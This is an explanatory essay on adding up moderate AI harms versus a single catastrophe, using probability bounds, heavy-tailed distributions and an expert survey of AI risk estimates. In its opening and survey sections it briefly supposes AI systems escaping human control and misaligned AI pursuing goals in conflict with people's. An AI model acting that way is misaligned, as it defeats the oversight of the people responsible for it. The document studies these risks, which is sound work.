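# Whether many moderate AI harms can together be as serious as one catastrophe, and how to add them up

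## What is being compared when many moderate harms are set against one catastrophe?

Criminals use artificial intelligence for fraud and cyberattacks, and propagandists use it to produce disinformation. Employers may use it to replace workers, and a few companies or governments may use it to gather power. Researchers also worry about a single, much larger disaster, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control. Public debate has mostly treated the smaller harms and the single disaster separately. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, told CNN in 2023 that his concerns "are different" from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the interview as one example of this widespread separation.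 Treating the two separately leaves open whether enough of the smaller harms could together be as serious as the single disaster.

Suppose there are ten possible AI harms, such as a year of voice-cloning fraud, a run of ransomware attacks on hospitals, and a slump in one profession's wages. Each would cost $20 billion and has a 50% chance of happening in the next ten years. Suppose there is also one possible catastrophe, a pandemic that terrorists start using a virus they designed with AI help. It would cost $10 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening in the same period. The numbers are imaginary, and dollars are a crude measure of a pandemic, but the example is enough to show how many questions the comparison leaves unanswered.

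Each of the ten is a harm channel, a distinct way AI could cause harm. Each would also be a moderate harm, serious enough to matter but well below the threshold for catastrophe on the scale in use. The obvious way to compare the two sides is by expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm times its probability, summed over the possibilities. This is 10 × 0.5 × $20 billion, or $100 billion, for the ten harms, and 0.01 × $10 trillion, also $100 billion, for the pandemic.

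The two sides therefore tie only if "risk" means the probability of an unwanted event times its severity. Kasirzadeh lists three other meanings in use: the event itself, its cause, and its probability. None of these produces a tie, since each of the ten harms is fifty times as likely as the pandemic, but the pandemic is five hundred times as large as any of them.

### Four claims that sound alike

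Someone who says that the ten harms are together as serious as the pandemic could mean any of these:

- The expected harm of the set equals that of the disaster.
- The set is likely to produce a total of catastrophic size.
- The harms will act on one another and so cause a catastrophe.
- The set deserves the same concern as the disaster, whatever its total comes to.

In the example, the numbers make the expected harms equal. Checking this requires only a size and a probability for each channel. It doesn't matter whether the harms tend to occur together, because the expected total is the sum of the expected harms either way. But if occurring together changes how much damage each harm does, sizes estimated one channel at a time are the wrong numbers to add.

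Saying that many moderate harms will probably add up to a catastrophe is a stronger claim than saying they equal one in expected harm. The ten harms can cost at most $200 billion, and only if all ten happen. If a catastrophe is anything above $100 billion, at least six must happen, and the chance of that depends on whether the harms tend to happen together. If the threshold is $10 trillion, even all ten would reach only 2% of it, so the set can match the pandemic in expected harm and still have no chance of being a catastrophe. A set can also be very likely to pass the threshold but have much less expected harm than a single disaster. If each of the ten harms had a 99% probability, their total would almost certainly pass $100 billion, but a 10% chance of a $100 trillion disaster would carry about fifty times as much expected harm.

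The claim that moderate harms could interact to produce a catastrophe is about causation more than addition. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a "polycrisis", a cluster of harms that together do much more damage than the sum of what each would do in isolation. Kasirzadeh has a related "accumulative" hypothesis, in which small disruptions wear down a society until a further shock breaks it. If either mechanism is at work, ten harms estimated at $200 billion could cost trillions. Showing that it is at work takes evidence about causes, and better estimates of each harm on its own would not help much.

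The claim that many moderate harms deserve as much concern as one catastrophe is a moral one. Someone could accept it even if they think the moderate harms add up to little, perhaps because fraud and job loss fall on people who are already badly off. Someone else could agree that the expected harms are equal and still reject the claim, because they believe no number of modest losses adds up to a death. A forecast will not settle this dispute, since both people may agree on every number in it.

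### How large is a catastrophe?

A catastrophe is a harm above some very high threshold, but thresholds differ widely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk on a five-level scale. The top level, "catastrophic", means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm of similar scale, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The level below, "severe", covers up to a million deaths, or losses between $100 million and $10 billion.

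Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, set a higher threshold, though specifically for *global* catastrophes. Ten thousand deaths or $10 billion of damage is too little, ten million deaths or $10 trillion is enough, and they decline to draw a line in between. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count people affected rather than killed. They call a risk catastrophic if it would affect about 10% of the world's population and humanity could eventually recover. The highest threshold, 800 million deaths, comes from a forecasting tournament that Saeri and colleagues mention for comparison, and is 800 times their own.

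The implied exchange rate between lives and money also varies. If both figures in a definition mark the same degree of badness, one death is equivalent to $100,000 in Saeri and colleagues' definition and $1 million in Bostrom and Cirkovic's. It would be unfair to hold either team to these rates. Saeri and colleagues warn that their anchors may not match, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. But anyone who wants to add fraud losses to deaths from cyberattacks on hospitals needs such a rate, and the published scales imply different ones.

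The WannaCry cyberattack, which involved no AI, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, a figure that Bales cites. Roughly 800 attacks of that cost would add up to $100 billion, and 80,000 would add up to $10 trillion. Whether a harm counts as "moderate" also depends on the threshold for catastrophe. A harm that kills 200,000 people is moderate if the threshold is ten million deaths, but hardly so if it is one million.

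An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Permanence matters more here than the death toll. Grey and Segerie class the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, as a disaster that allows recovery. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out that a world that locks in a deeply flawed ideology could be an existential catastrophe with no spike in deaths or economic damage, and its inhabitants might even like it. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, therefore counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it is at least about as bad as premature human extinction, whatever form it takes. A set of AI harms could pass the $100 billion threshold several times over and still be far less bad than extinction.

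### Ord's single decisive event

The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) supplied the standard definition of existential catastrophe. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord takes a catastrophe in the usual sense to be a "single decisive event", as opposed to several events that are only "bad in sum". He holds that an existential catastrophe has to be the moment at which humanity failed. On this usage, ten moderate harms are not a catastrophe, however much damage they do together.

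That settles what to call them, but not how bad they are or how much anyone should spend to prevent them. Suppose two countries each lose a million people, one in a single week and the other through ten smaller disasters over a decade. Ord's word applies only to the first country's loss, though the death tolls are equal. Someone might still think the sudden loss is worse because it leaves no time to adapt between blows. That could well be right, but it is a claim about recovery and needs its own argument. Bostrom and Cirkovic give one for existential risks, arguing that nobody recovers from an existential disaster, so nobody can learn from one.

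Usage is also probably not as strict as Ord suggests. Bostrom and Cirkovic's list of past global catastrophes includes the famines in British India and the deaths of Native Americans from smallpox and other diseases after Europeans arrived. Each of these combines several events that were bad in sum. They add that the list could grow, depending on how one has "individuated and classified" the misfortunes.

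Ord's own examples also use a very broad idea of an event. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* collects several of them. One is climate change whose worst effects arrive much later, where Ord dates the catastrophe to the point of no return. Another is an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress, after which nothing would look like a disaster. A series of moderate harms could likewise carry a society past a point of no return, and so lead to a catastrophe by Ord's definition without themselves being one. Bales adopts Ord's account of existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but still asks whether a set of AI harms could "cause or constitute" one.

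It is also hard to say where an event stops. Greaves observes that people naturally count the deaths in the Boxing Day tsunami as part of the tsunami. With COVID-19, it is less clear whether the lost schooling and economic damage of later years are part of the pandemic or only follow from it. With an existential catastrophe, most of the loss comes afterwards, across the whole future that humanity would otherwise have had. Greaves argues that if only the harm inside the event counted, the standard examples would no longer qualify as existential catastrophes. Most of the badness of even a single decisive event therefore comes from adding up losses over a very long time.

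### Dividing harm into channels

The number ten in the example is arbitrary. Bales, who calls a channel a "harm factor", notes that anyone can divide disinformation into the disinformation people spread on Monday, the disinformation they spread on Tuesday, and so on, which turns one factor into seven without changing anything in the world. Bales proposes asking whether it is "natural and useful" to consider the factors separately, which is a matter of degree.

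Published lists divide AI risks in different ways. Grey and Segerie sort them into three groups by cause: misuse by people, AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and effects that emerge as AI spreads through society. Bales discusses seven factors. Saeri and colleagues use 24 categories, from a taxonomy that Peter Slattery and colleagues distilled from 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks. None of these is the true number. The three groups make the risks easier to explain. The 24 categories are broad partly because a finer list would have required too many ratings from experts over three rounds of surveys. As a result, a heading like "weapons & cyberattacks" includes both national programmes for autonomous weapons and lone attackers with off-the-shelf tools. The number 24 therefore adds no support to an argument that starts from "there are 24 ways for AI to go wrong".

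Splitting a harm into smaller harms that don't overlap doesn't change the total expected harm. If each $20 billion harm is split into ten $2 billion harms, each with the same 50% chance, the expected total is still $100 billion. Overlapping categories, however, can inflate the total. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that AI help with a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "weapons & cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", their heading for what AI systems are able to do. Adding the expected harm under both headings would count the same weapon twice. Bales warns about double counting in a footnote but doesn't discuss it further.

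The division into channels matters most when someone compares each channel with a threshold separately. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after pilot tests, partly because estimates of current damage had already passed the lower figure. The change left a gap in the scale, so a $20 billion loss, like each of the ten in the example, is now neither severe nor catastrophic. The estimate they cite is of the yearly cost of cybercrime, which is a sum over a vast number of separate crimes. In effect, they allowed harm to add up within a channel but did not assess how likely the channels are to produce catastrophes jointly. If fraud and cyberattacks were merged into one channel, it would reach $100 billion sooner, and if both were split by country, perhaps no channel would ever reach it, even though the crimes and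 victims would be the same.

The best way to divide the harms therefore depends on the purpose. For adding up expected harm, the channels should not overlap. For asking whether harms make one another worse, it is useful to separate harms where one might feed another, such as disinformation and unemployment, but not to divide them by day. A regulator may prefer to divide by cause, because deliberate misuse and accidents call for different remedies. Whatever the division, Bales requires only that enough of the harms occur, not all of them, and how many are enough depends on their sizes and on where the line for a catastrophe lies.

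## How likely is it that enough of the harms occur to add up to a catastrophe?

Each of the ten $20 billion harms has a 50% chance of happening, and at least six must happen for the total to exceed $100 billion. If the harms are independent, meaning that one happening doesn't change the chances of the others, the probability of six or more is about 38%. If they are not independent, the probability could be anything from 0 to 83%. The expected total is $100 billion in every case.

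### Why expected harms add and probabilities don't

Let X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ be the damage from each of n channels, counting a harm that never happens as zero. Then

E[X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ] = E[X₁] + E[X₂] + … + E[Xₙ]

where E stands for the expected value. The equation holds under any dependence. Take two harms that each cost $20 billion and have a 50% chance. If they always happen together, the total is $40 billion half the time and nothing the other half. If exactly one of them always happens, the total is $20 billion every time. The average is $20 billion either way, but the chance of losing $40 billion is 50% in one case and zero in the other.

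Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, use this kind of sum for a single AI system. They define its risk as the expected size of the harm it causes over some period, and split this into parts for the system's data, hardware and models. They note that the parts may not be causally independent, and they include any interactions in the three figures. The sum doesn't require independence, provided the three figures include those interactions.

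Addition also works within a single channel, such as ransomware. The yearly cost of ransomware is the sum of the costs of a varying number of attacks, and its expected value is the expected number of attacks times the mean cost of one. The textbook *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails* (Nair, Wierman and Zwart) gives this rule, called Wald's equation, for the case where the number of events is independent of their sizes. If attacks tend to cost more in years with more attacks, the product underestimates the expected yearly cost.

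Probabilities need more care. If the harms are independent and have probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, then

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

because the product of the brackets is the chance that none of them happens. If all n harms have the same probability p, the chance of at least k of them is

P(at least k) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j from k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j harms out of n.

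Suppose ten independent harms each have a 30% chance of happening. The chance that none happens is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the chance that at least one happens is 97%. The chance is 62% for at least three and 5% for at least six. Even if a catastrophe doesn't require all ten harms, its probability therefore depends heavily on how many it does require.

### When the dependence is unknown

Even if we know only the separate probabilities and nothing about the dependence between the harms, we can still put limits on the chance that at least one occurs. That chance is no lower than the largest single probability and no higher than the sum of the probabilities (or 1, if the sum is greater than 1). For the ten harms at 30%, it ranges from 30%, if all ten happen together or not at all, to 100%, if they overlap as little as possible.

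The limits are more useful when the harms are rare. If ten harms each have a 1% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is between 1% and 10%, and assuming independence gives 9.6%. So for rare harms, assuming independence can greatly overstate the chance of at least one harm, by nearly tenfold in this example, but can only slightly understate it.

Assuming that harms are independent can badly understate the chance that many of them occur. Suppose there are ten harms, each with a 30% chance. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 97% and the chance of at least six is 5%. Now suppose they share a cause, such as the public release of a model that makes every kind of attack easier. The cause is present half the time, and each harm independently has a 50% chance when it is present and a 10% chance when it is absent. Each harm still has a 30% chance overall, and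 the expected number of harms is still three. But the chance of at least one falls to 83%, and the chance of at least six rises to 19%.

| Ten harms, each with a 30% chance | At least one | At least three | At least six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 97% | 62% | 5% |
| Shared cause | 83% | 51% | 19% |
| All ten happen together or not at all | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Lowest possible under any dependence | 30% | 12.5% | 0% |
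| Highest possible under any dependence | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The shared cause makes it more likely that none of the harms happen, and also more likely that many do. This takes only a modest correlation of about 0.19 between any two harms. At least if six harms are enough for a catastrophe, some arrangements make one more likely than it would be if all the harms happened together or not at all. The 50% in the last row comes from a contrived arrangement in which exactly six harms happen half the time and none happen otherwise.

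Experts asked about each harm separately would answer 30% in every one of these cases. To tell whether the chance of six or more harms is 5% or 19%, someone has to ask them about the cause too. If the cause is present, the chance is 38%, and if it is absent, the chance is about 1 in 7,000. Finding out whether it is present would be far more useful than refining any of the ten separate estimates.

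### Many moderate harms or one huge one?

So far each harm has had a fixed size, so a large total required many of them to happen. Real harms vary in size. Cyberattacks that usually cost $20 billion a year might occasionally cost $1 trillion, and that channel alone could then pass the threshold. Whether a catastrophic total is more likely to come from many harms or from one very large one depends on the tail of the size distribution, meaning how fast the probability of exceeding a given size falls as the size grows.

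The exponential distribution is the dividing line. Under it, each further step of the same length cuts the remaining probability by the same factor. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its tail eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. The formal condition, as *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) states it, is that E[e^(sX)] is infinite for every s above zero. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, or power law. With a minimum of 1 and an index of α,

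P(X > x) = 1 / x^α

so each doubling of the size cuts the probability by the same factor. If α is 1.5, a harm above 200 is 2.8 times rarer than one above 100. Under an exponential distribution with the same mean, it is about 300 trillion times rarer.

Most heavy-tailed distributions that anyone uses are also subexponential. This means that for independent X₁, …, Xₙ with the same distribution,

P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > t) ~ n × P(X₁ > t)

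where "~" means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as t grows. The right-hand side is also, for large t, the chance that at least one of the n harms is above t by itself. So a very large total has almost the same probability as a very large single harm. If the total is enormous, it is almost certainly because one harm was enormous and the others were more or less ordinary. This is the "single big jump" result, which Nair and colleagues call the catastrophe principle.

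Common light-tailed distributions have the opposite property, which the textbook calls the conspiracy principle. As t grows, the chance that any one harm exceeds t becomes negligible compared with the chance that the sum does. For two exponential harms with mean m, the sum exceeds t with probability e^(−t/m) × (1 + t/m), and the larger harm exceeds t with probability about 2e^(−t/m). The second probability divided by the first is about 2 / (1 + t/m), which shrinks towards zero. Rhee (2019) said in a conference talk that rare events across a whole system arise because "EVERYTHING goes wrong" when tails are light, and because of "A FEW Catastrophes" when tails are heavy.

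If ten independent channels of harm each have a mean size of 3, in any unit, their expected total is 30 however heavy the tails of their distributions are. The threshold for catastrophe in this example is 100.

If harm sizes are exponentially distributed, the ten channels together exceed 100 with a probability of about 6 in 10 million. The chance that any one of them exceeds 100 alone is about 3 in 100 trillion, so a total above 100 almost always comes from several channels. The largest channel contributes 29% of the total on average, about three times an equal share.

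If sizes follow a Pareto distribution (index 1.5, minimum 1), each of the ten channels has a 0.1% chance of exceeding 100 by itself, and the chance that at least one does is about 1%. The total exceeds 100 about 1.5% of the time, roughly 25,000 times as often as with exponential sizes. In about two-thirds of those Pareto cases, one channel exceeds 100 by itself, and in most of the others a single channel still supplies at least half the total.

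Real channels won't all have the same kind of tail. *The principle of a single big jump* extends the result to independent quantities whose tails are multiples of a common subexponential one. A channel with a much lighter tail can then be left out of the calculation for very large totals. If nine of the ten channels are exponential and one is Pareto, the nine account for 90% of the expected harm, but adding them to the Pareto channel only raises the chance of passing 100 from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 600.

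At least when the channels are independent, the moderate harms can make up nearly all of the expected harm but add rather little to the chance of a catastrophe. Eliminating all nine would do a great deal of good but leave most of the catastrophic risk in place.

The number of channels still matters when harms are heavy-tailed, mainly because each channel is another chance of a single disaster. Ten Pareto channels are about ten times as likely as one to produce a single harm above 100. The accumulation of smaller harms across channels adds very little to the risk of catastrophe.

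These results are for totals far above the expected total. If the threshold is 40 instead of 100, the exponential and Pareto channels each have a 10% to 15% chance of exceeding it. If the threshold is below the expected total, ordinary harms can exceed it without bad luck. When assessing a claim that moderate harms will "add up", it therefore helps to compare the threshold with the expected total first.

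### How heavy are the tails of real disasters?

Wars have a long statistical record. The median interstate war since 1823 killed 7,900 soldiers in battle (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025, *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*). The Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) fitted a power law to the 51 wars between 1823 and 2003 with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The fitted exponent of 1.53 describes the probability density, so the index α used above is one lower, at 0.53. On this model, multiplying a death toll by ten makes a war at least that deadly only 3.4 times as rare, and another war at least as deadly as the Second World War has a 43% chance of starting within a century.

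Death tolls from other disasters look similar. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) reports density exponents of about 1.5 for earthquakes and wildfires, 1.65 for storms and 1.8 for miscellaneous accidents, which correspond to indices between 0.5 and 0.8.

Expected harms are hard to add up if the index is below 1, because a pure power law with such an index has an infinite mean. In practice the mean is finite, since no disaster can kill more people than are alive. But it depends heavily on disasters larger than any on record, so the average of past cases is a poor guide to it.

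Data on pandemics show how hard it is to estimate such a tail. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million, with the Black Death accounting for nearly 40% of all the deaths. They estimate the inverse of the tail index at 1.62, which puts the index at about 0.6. After capping deaths at the world population, they estimate the true mean at 7 million, well above the recorded mean. But the standard error of the 1.62 estimate is 0.52, so a tail with a finite mean is within two standard errors.

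In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, Corral (2020) reanalysed the same data and got an index of 0.34 from a power-law fit. A log-normal distribution, whose tail eventually falls faster than any power law, fitted equally well. Simulated log-normal data were indistinguishable from the real record on both tests that Cirillo and Taleb relied on. Corral also points out that the list has only one epidemic, the Black Death, between a Japanese smallpox outbreak in 735 and the year 1485. Presumably many others were never recorded or were missed by the compilers.

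Later and narrower records don't resolve the question. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, found a power-law tail with an exponent of −0.71 in epidemics since 1600. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) estimated an index of about 1.05 for outbreaks between 1960 and 2015, but its data mostly leave out pandemics, the events that matter most here.

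This dispute doesn't much affect the question of one harm or many, because the log-normal is also subexponential and so the single big jump result holds whichever side is right. It matters a lot for estimating the probability of a pandemic larger than the Black Death, since a power law makes the most extreme events more likely.

Cyberattacks are the closest of these cases to AI harms. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) analyses loss data in which the mean loss is about 160 times the median and higher than 90% of all losses. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) estimates tail indices below 1 for losses between 2008 and 2020 in most business sectors and risk categories, and warns that such losses may be uninsurable. If AI makes attacks cheaper without changing the shape of the loss distribution, a few incidents could cause most of the added damage.

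Not every AI harm can be assumed to have a heavy tail, but the way a harm grows gives some clue about whether one is likely. Clauset and colleagues multiplied each year's battle deaths in a war by a random escalation factor to get the next year's. They found that this process could reproduce the historical sizes of wars, while models without escalation produced too few large ones. Civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very large, and the record has fewer enormous ones. *The transition from homeostasis to stochasticity induced catastrophe* (2024) describes a related model in which random shocks multiply a quantity. As these shocks get stronger, the system moves from extremes that require many contributions to extremes that require only one.

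By this reasoning, self-copying malware and engineered viruses probably belong with the heavy-tailed cases, since every infection can cause more infections. The total harm from ten thousand separate voice-cloning frauds is closer to a simple sum of the individual harms. A wage slump in one profession can't cost more in wages than the profession earns, which limits how large the loss can be. Measurements of the tails would be better evidence than this reasoning, but it suggests that only some of the harms on a list of "moderate" AI harms could cause a catastrophe alone.

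The measured tail also depends on what is counted as one event. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) finds density exponents of around 2.5 for separate events within a war and 1.5 to 1.7 for whole wars. These correspond to a tail index of about 1.5 for the separate events and 0.5 to 0.7 for whole wars. A channel made of individual cyberattacks could likewise have a different tail from one made of whole hacking campaigns, even if both describe the same damage.

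### Where the single big jump result stops working

The result holds in the limit as the threshold goes to infinity, so it is only an approximation at any real threshold. In the Pareto example, the formula n × P(X₁ > t) gives 1%, but the actual chance of a total above 100 is about 1.5%, because the other nine channels usually contribute part of the total. The gap would be wider with more channels or a lower threshold. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) is largely about such cases, where there is more than one observation but not the infinitely many that standard theory assumes.

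World population also limits the death toll, but this makes little difference for a threshold of ten million deaths, since the population is hundreds of times larger. Near extinction, the power law can no longer hold. Death tolls estimated separately for each channel can't simply be added there either, because a person killed by a pandemic cannot also die in a war, so the sum would count some people more than once.

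Dependence matters more than either of these for AI harms. The simple version of the result assumes that the channels are independent. It fails if they all rise and fall together, since they then contribute equally to any total. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) studies the cases in between, where quantities are independent once a shared factor is known. The single-big-jump result still holds if the dependence is weak enough. In one of the paper's examples, a single big jump explains only some of the very large totals.

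A shared cause can also make it much more likely that moderate harms add up to a catastrophe. In the earlier example of ten exponential channels, the total exceeded 100 with a probability of about 6 in 10 million. Suppose that in 1% of futures all ten channels get worse at once, perhaps because every defence relied on the same AI model and attackers found a way around it. In those futures each channel has a mean of 15 instead of 3. The overall mean per channel rises only from 3 to 3.12, but the chance of a total above 100 rises to nearly 9 in 1,000, which is more than half the chance with ten heavy-tailed channels. In about 98% of the cases where the total exceeds 100, no single channel exceeds 100 by itself.

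## What estimates exist for separate AI harms, and can they be added?

The probabilities so far have been hypothetical. The closest thing to a set of comparable estimates for real AI harms is a June 2026 study by Saeri and colleagues, which gives a separate probability of catastrophe for each of 24 risks. The study doesn't estimate how the risks depend on one another, so the chance of at least one catastrophe from its top five could be anywhere from 21.5% to 89.9%. Adding up the harm itself is even harder, because the study's severity scale puts deaths, dollars and the loss of democracy on the same five levels, which allows a rough ranking but not a sum.

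### What the experts estimated

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. As defined earlier, catastrophic harm includes outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Each expert did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short, and they accept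 that experts may have imagined different policies.

Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, no risk fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%. Three of these were at 12% (dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; environmental harm) and two were at 11% (inequality and unemployment; power centralization).

These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

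| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 7% |

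The 7% for false information comes from a trade-press account, PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. The same article gives 17% for environmental harm under business as usual. Mitigations lowered the figure for AI misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with people's, by 8 points to 9%, so it was also about 17% without them. Both are more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe, yet neither is in the top five. This is because of how the study averages its severity scores, as discussed below.

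### From five probabilities to one

By the rules from the previous section, the five business-as-usual figures put the chance of at least one catastrophe between 21.5%, the largest of them, and 89.9%, their sum. If the five are independent, it is

1 − (0.785 × 0.790 × 0.834 × 0.820 × 0.872) = 63%

The chance that two or more of them do so is 22% if they are independent, and could be anywhere from 0% to 45% if they are not.

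The unknown dependence matters much more here than the imprecision of the separate figures. The 63% would fall to 50% if all five probabilities were at the bottom of their 95% intervals, and rise to 74% if all were at the top. That is a range of 24 points, while changing only the dependence can move the result by 68 points.

The calculation is even less informative for all 24 risks. Suppose the other 13 risks in the group of 18 have a 10% chance each and the remaining six have a 5% chance each, the lowest values the study allows. The chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 is then 93% if the risks are independent, but 21.5% if they coincide as much as possible.

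Saeri and colleagues warn against this sort of reading, because they did not assess the joint probability and think catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated. Their discussion suggests at least two reasons for correlation. A single AI model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development, so a failure to secure it would raise several risks at once. The experts also hold AI developers and governments most responsible for safety, and safeguards from both could weaken together, because companies under competitive pressure may push for looser regulation.

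If the risks share causes in this way, the chance of at least one catastrophe is probably below 63%, while the chance of several is higher than it would be if the risks were independent. We can't tell from the study by how much. With mitigations, the same five risks have a 12% to 49% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, or 40% if they are independent.

### Counting one catastrophe twice

Overlap is a different problem from dependence, because there is only one event and it appears under two headings.

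The two most dangerous headings in the study overlap in this way, as with biological weapons. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon, while "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from misuse, misalignment or accident. In the extreme case, every catastrophe that the experts imagined under "weapons and cyberattacks" would also be one they imagined under "dangerous capabilities". The chance of catastrophe under at least one of the two headings would then be 21.5%, instead of the 38% that independence would give, and the figure for all five headings would fall from 63% to 53%.

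"Competitive dynamics" has a related problem, since it is arguably a cause of harm rather than a harm itself. The study defines it as a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The race causes deaths only through such a system, and the resulting catastrophe will usually fit under another heading as well. Leaving out competitive dynamics too lowers the figure to 44%, although none of the experts' probabilities has changed. "Governance failure", which the experts put at about 14%, raises the same difficulty.

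Overlap distorts a sum of expected harms even more. Suppose each catastrophe costs $100 billion, the minimum on the scale. The expected harm from catastrophes is then $89.9 billion across the five risks, but only $52.3 billion if weapons and competitive dynamics are left out. As explained earlier, dependence can't cause this kind of error.

Saeri and colleagues say in their supplement that the taxonomy's designers meant its categories to be mutually exclusive, but they acknowledge in the paper that some of them overlap. Both statements make sense because the categories were made for sorting descriptions of risks from earlier documents. Slattery and colleagues put each description under the single heading that fitted it best, so that none would be counted twice. But an expert estimating the chance of a catastrophe from one heading has no reason to leave out scenarios that would fit slightly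 better under another.

A survey could avoid most of this by first asking experts for the chance of any AI catastrophe, then asking how that chance divides among causes. The experts would have estimated the joint probability directly, so there would be no need to calculate an upper limit for it.

### Are the probabilities too high?

Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasts of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, although the threshold for a catastrophe was 800 million deaths.

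If deaths from AI disasters followed a power law with an index between 0.5 and 0.8, like the deaths from earthquakes and storms in the previous section, passing a threshold 800 times higher would be 28 to 210 times less likely. The experts' 21.5% is about 60 times the highest tournament forecast and more than 2,000 times the lowest. So the stricter definition could explain the highest forecast but not the lowest. This is only a rough check, because many of the catastrophes the experts had in mind were presumably financial or political and would kill few people.

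Saeri and colleagues also say their results are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms. This is fairly weak support, since 2% is within an order of magnitude of 20%.

The choice of experts may explain some of the rest. They were specialists in AI risk, and specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Some volunteered through a public form. Of the 826 people invited by the team or through other participants, 163 took part. The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 120 reported expertise in dangerous capabilities but only 34 in environmental harm. Someone who has spent years on AI-designed weapons knows more about them than a general forecaster does, but may have chosen the subject because it already seemed alarming. This doesn't show that the forecasters are right, since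 neither group has a track record with AI catastrophes on this scale, none of which has happened yet.

The experts behind these averages also disagreed a lot, mostly over the probability of catastrophe, and especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and power centralization. This disagreement affects the joint probability too. Suppose a fifth of a panel thinks each of five risks has a 70% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the rest think the chance is 7.5%. The average is 20% for each risk. Treating the five averages as independent gives a 67% chance of at least one catastrophe and a 6% chance of three or more.

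But if the pessimists are right, they are right about all five risks. If there is a one-in-five chance that they are right, and the risks are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 46% and the chance of three or more is 17%. Uncertainty about whom to believe correlates the risks as a shared cause would, even if the risks themselves are unrelated. Averaging each risk separately loses this correlation. Calculating a joint probability for each expert first and then averaging those would recover some of it, but only for experts who rated all five risks.

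### Deaths, dollars and healthy years

To add up expected harm, we would need a common unit for the different harms, even if we knew their probabilities exactly. The study's scale does not provide a usable one.

The floor of the catastrophic level implies a rate of $100,000 per death. Governments that compare deaths with money use much higher rates. They usually start from the value of a statistical life, which is estimated from what people will pay for a slightly lower risk of dying, or the extra wages they accept for a slightly higher one. The US Department of Transportation adopted a value of $13.7 million for 2024. That equals 100,000 people each paying $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, which would prevent one expected death.

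At this rate, a million deaths are equivalent to $13.7 trillion, which is 137 times the study's financial threshold of $100 billion. A $100 billion loss is about as bad as 7,300 deaths, yet the study would class the loss as catastrophic and the deaths as only severe. The financial threshold is therefore far easier to reach than the death threshold. If two million workers each lost a year's pay of $50,000, the total would be $100 billion, and the study would put that harm on the same level as a million deaths.

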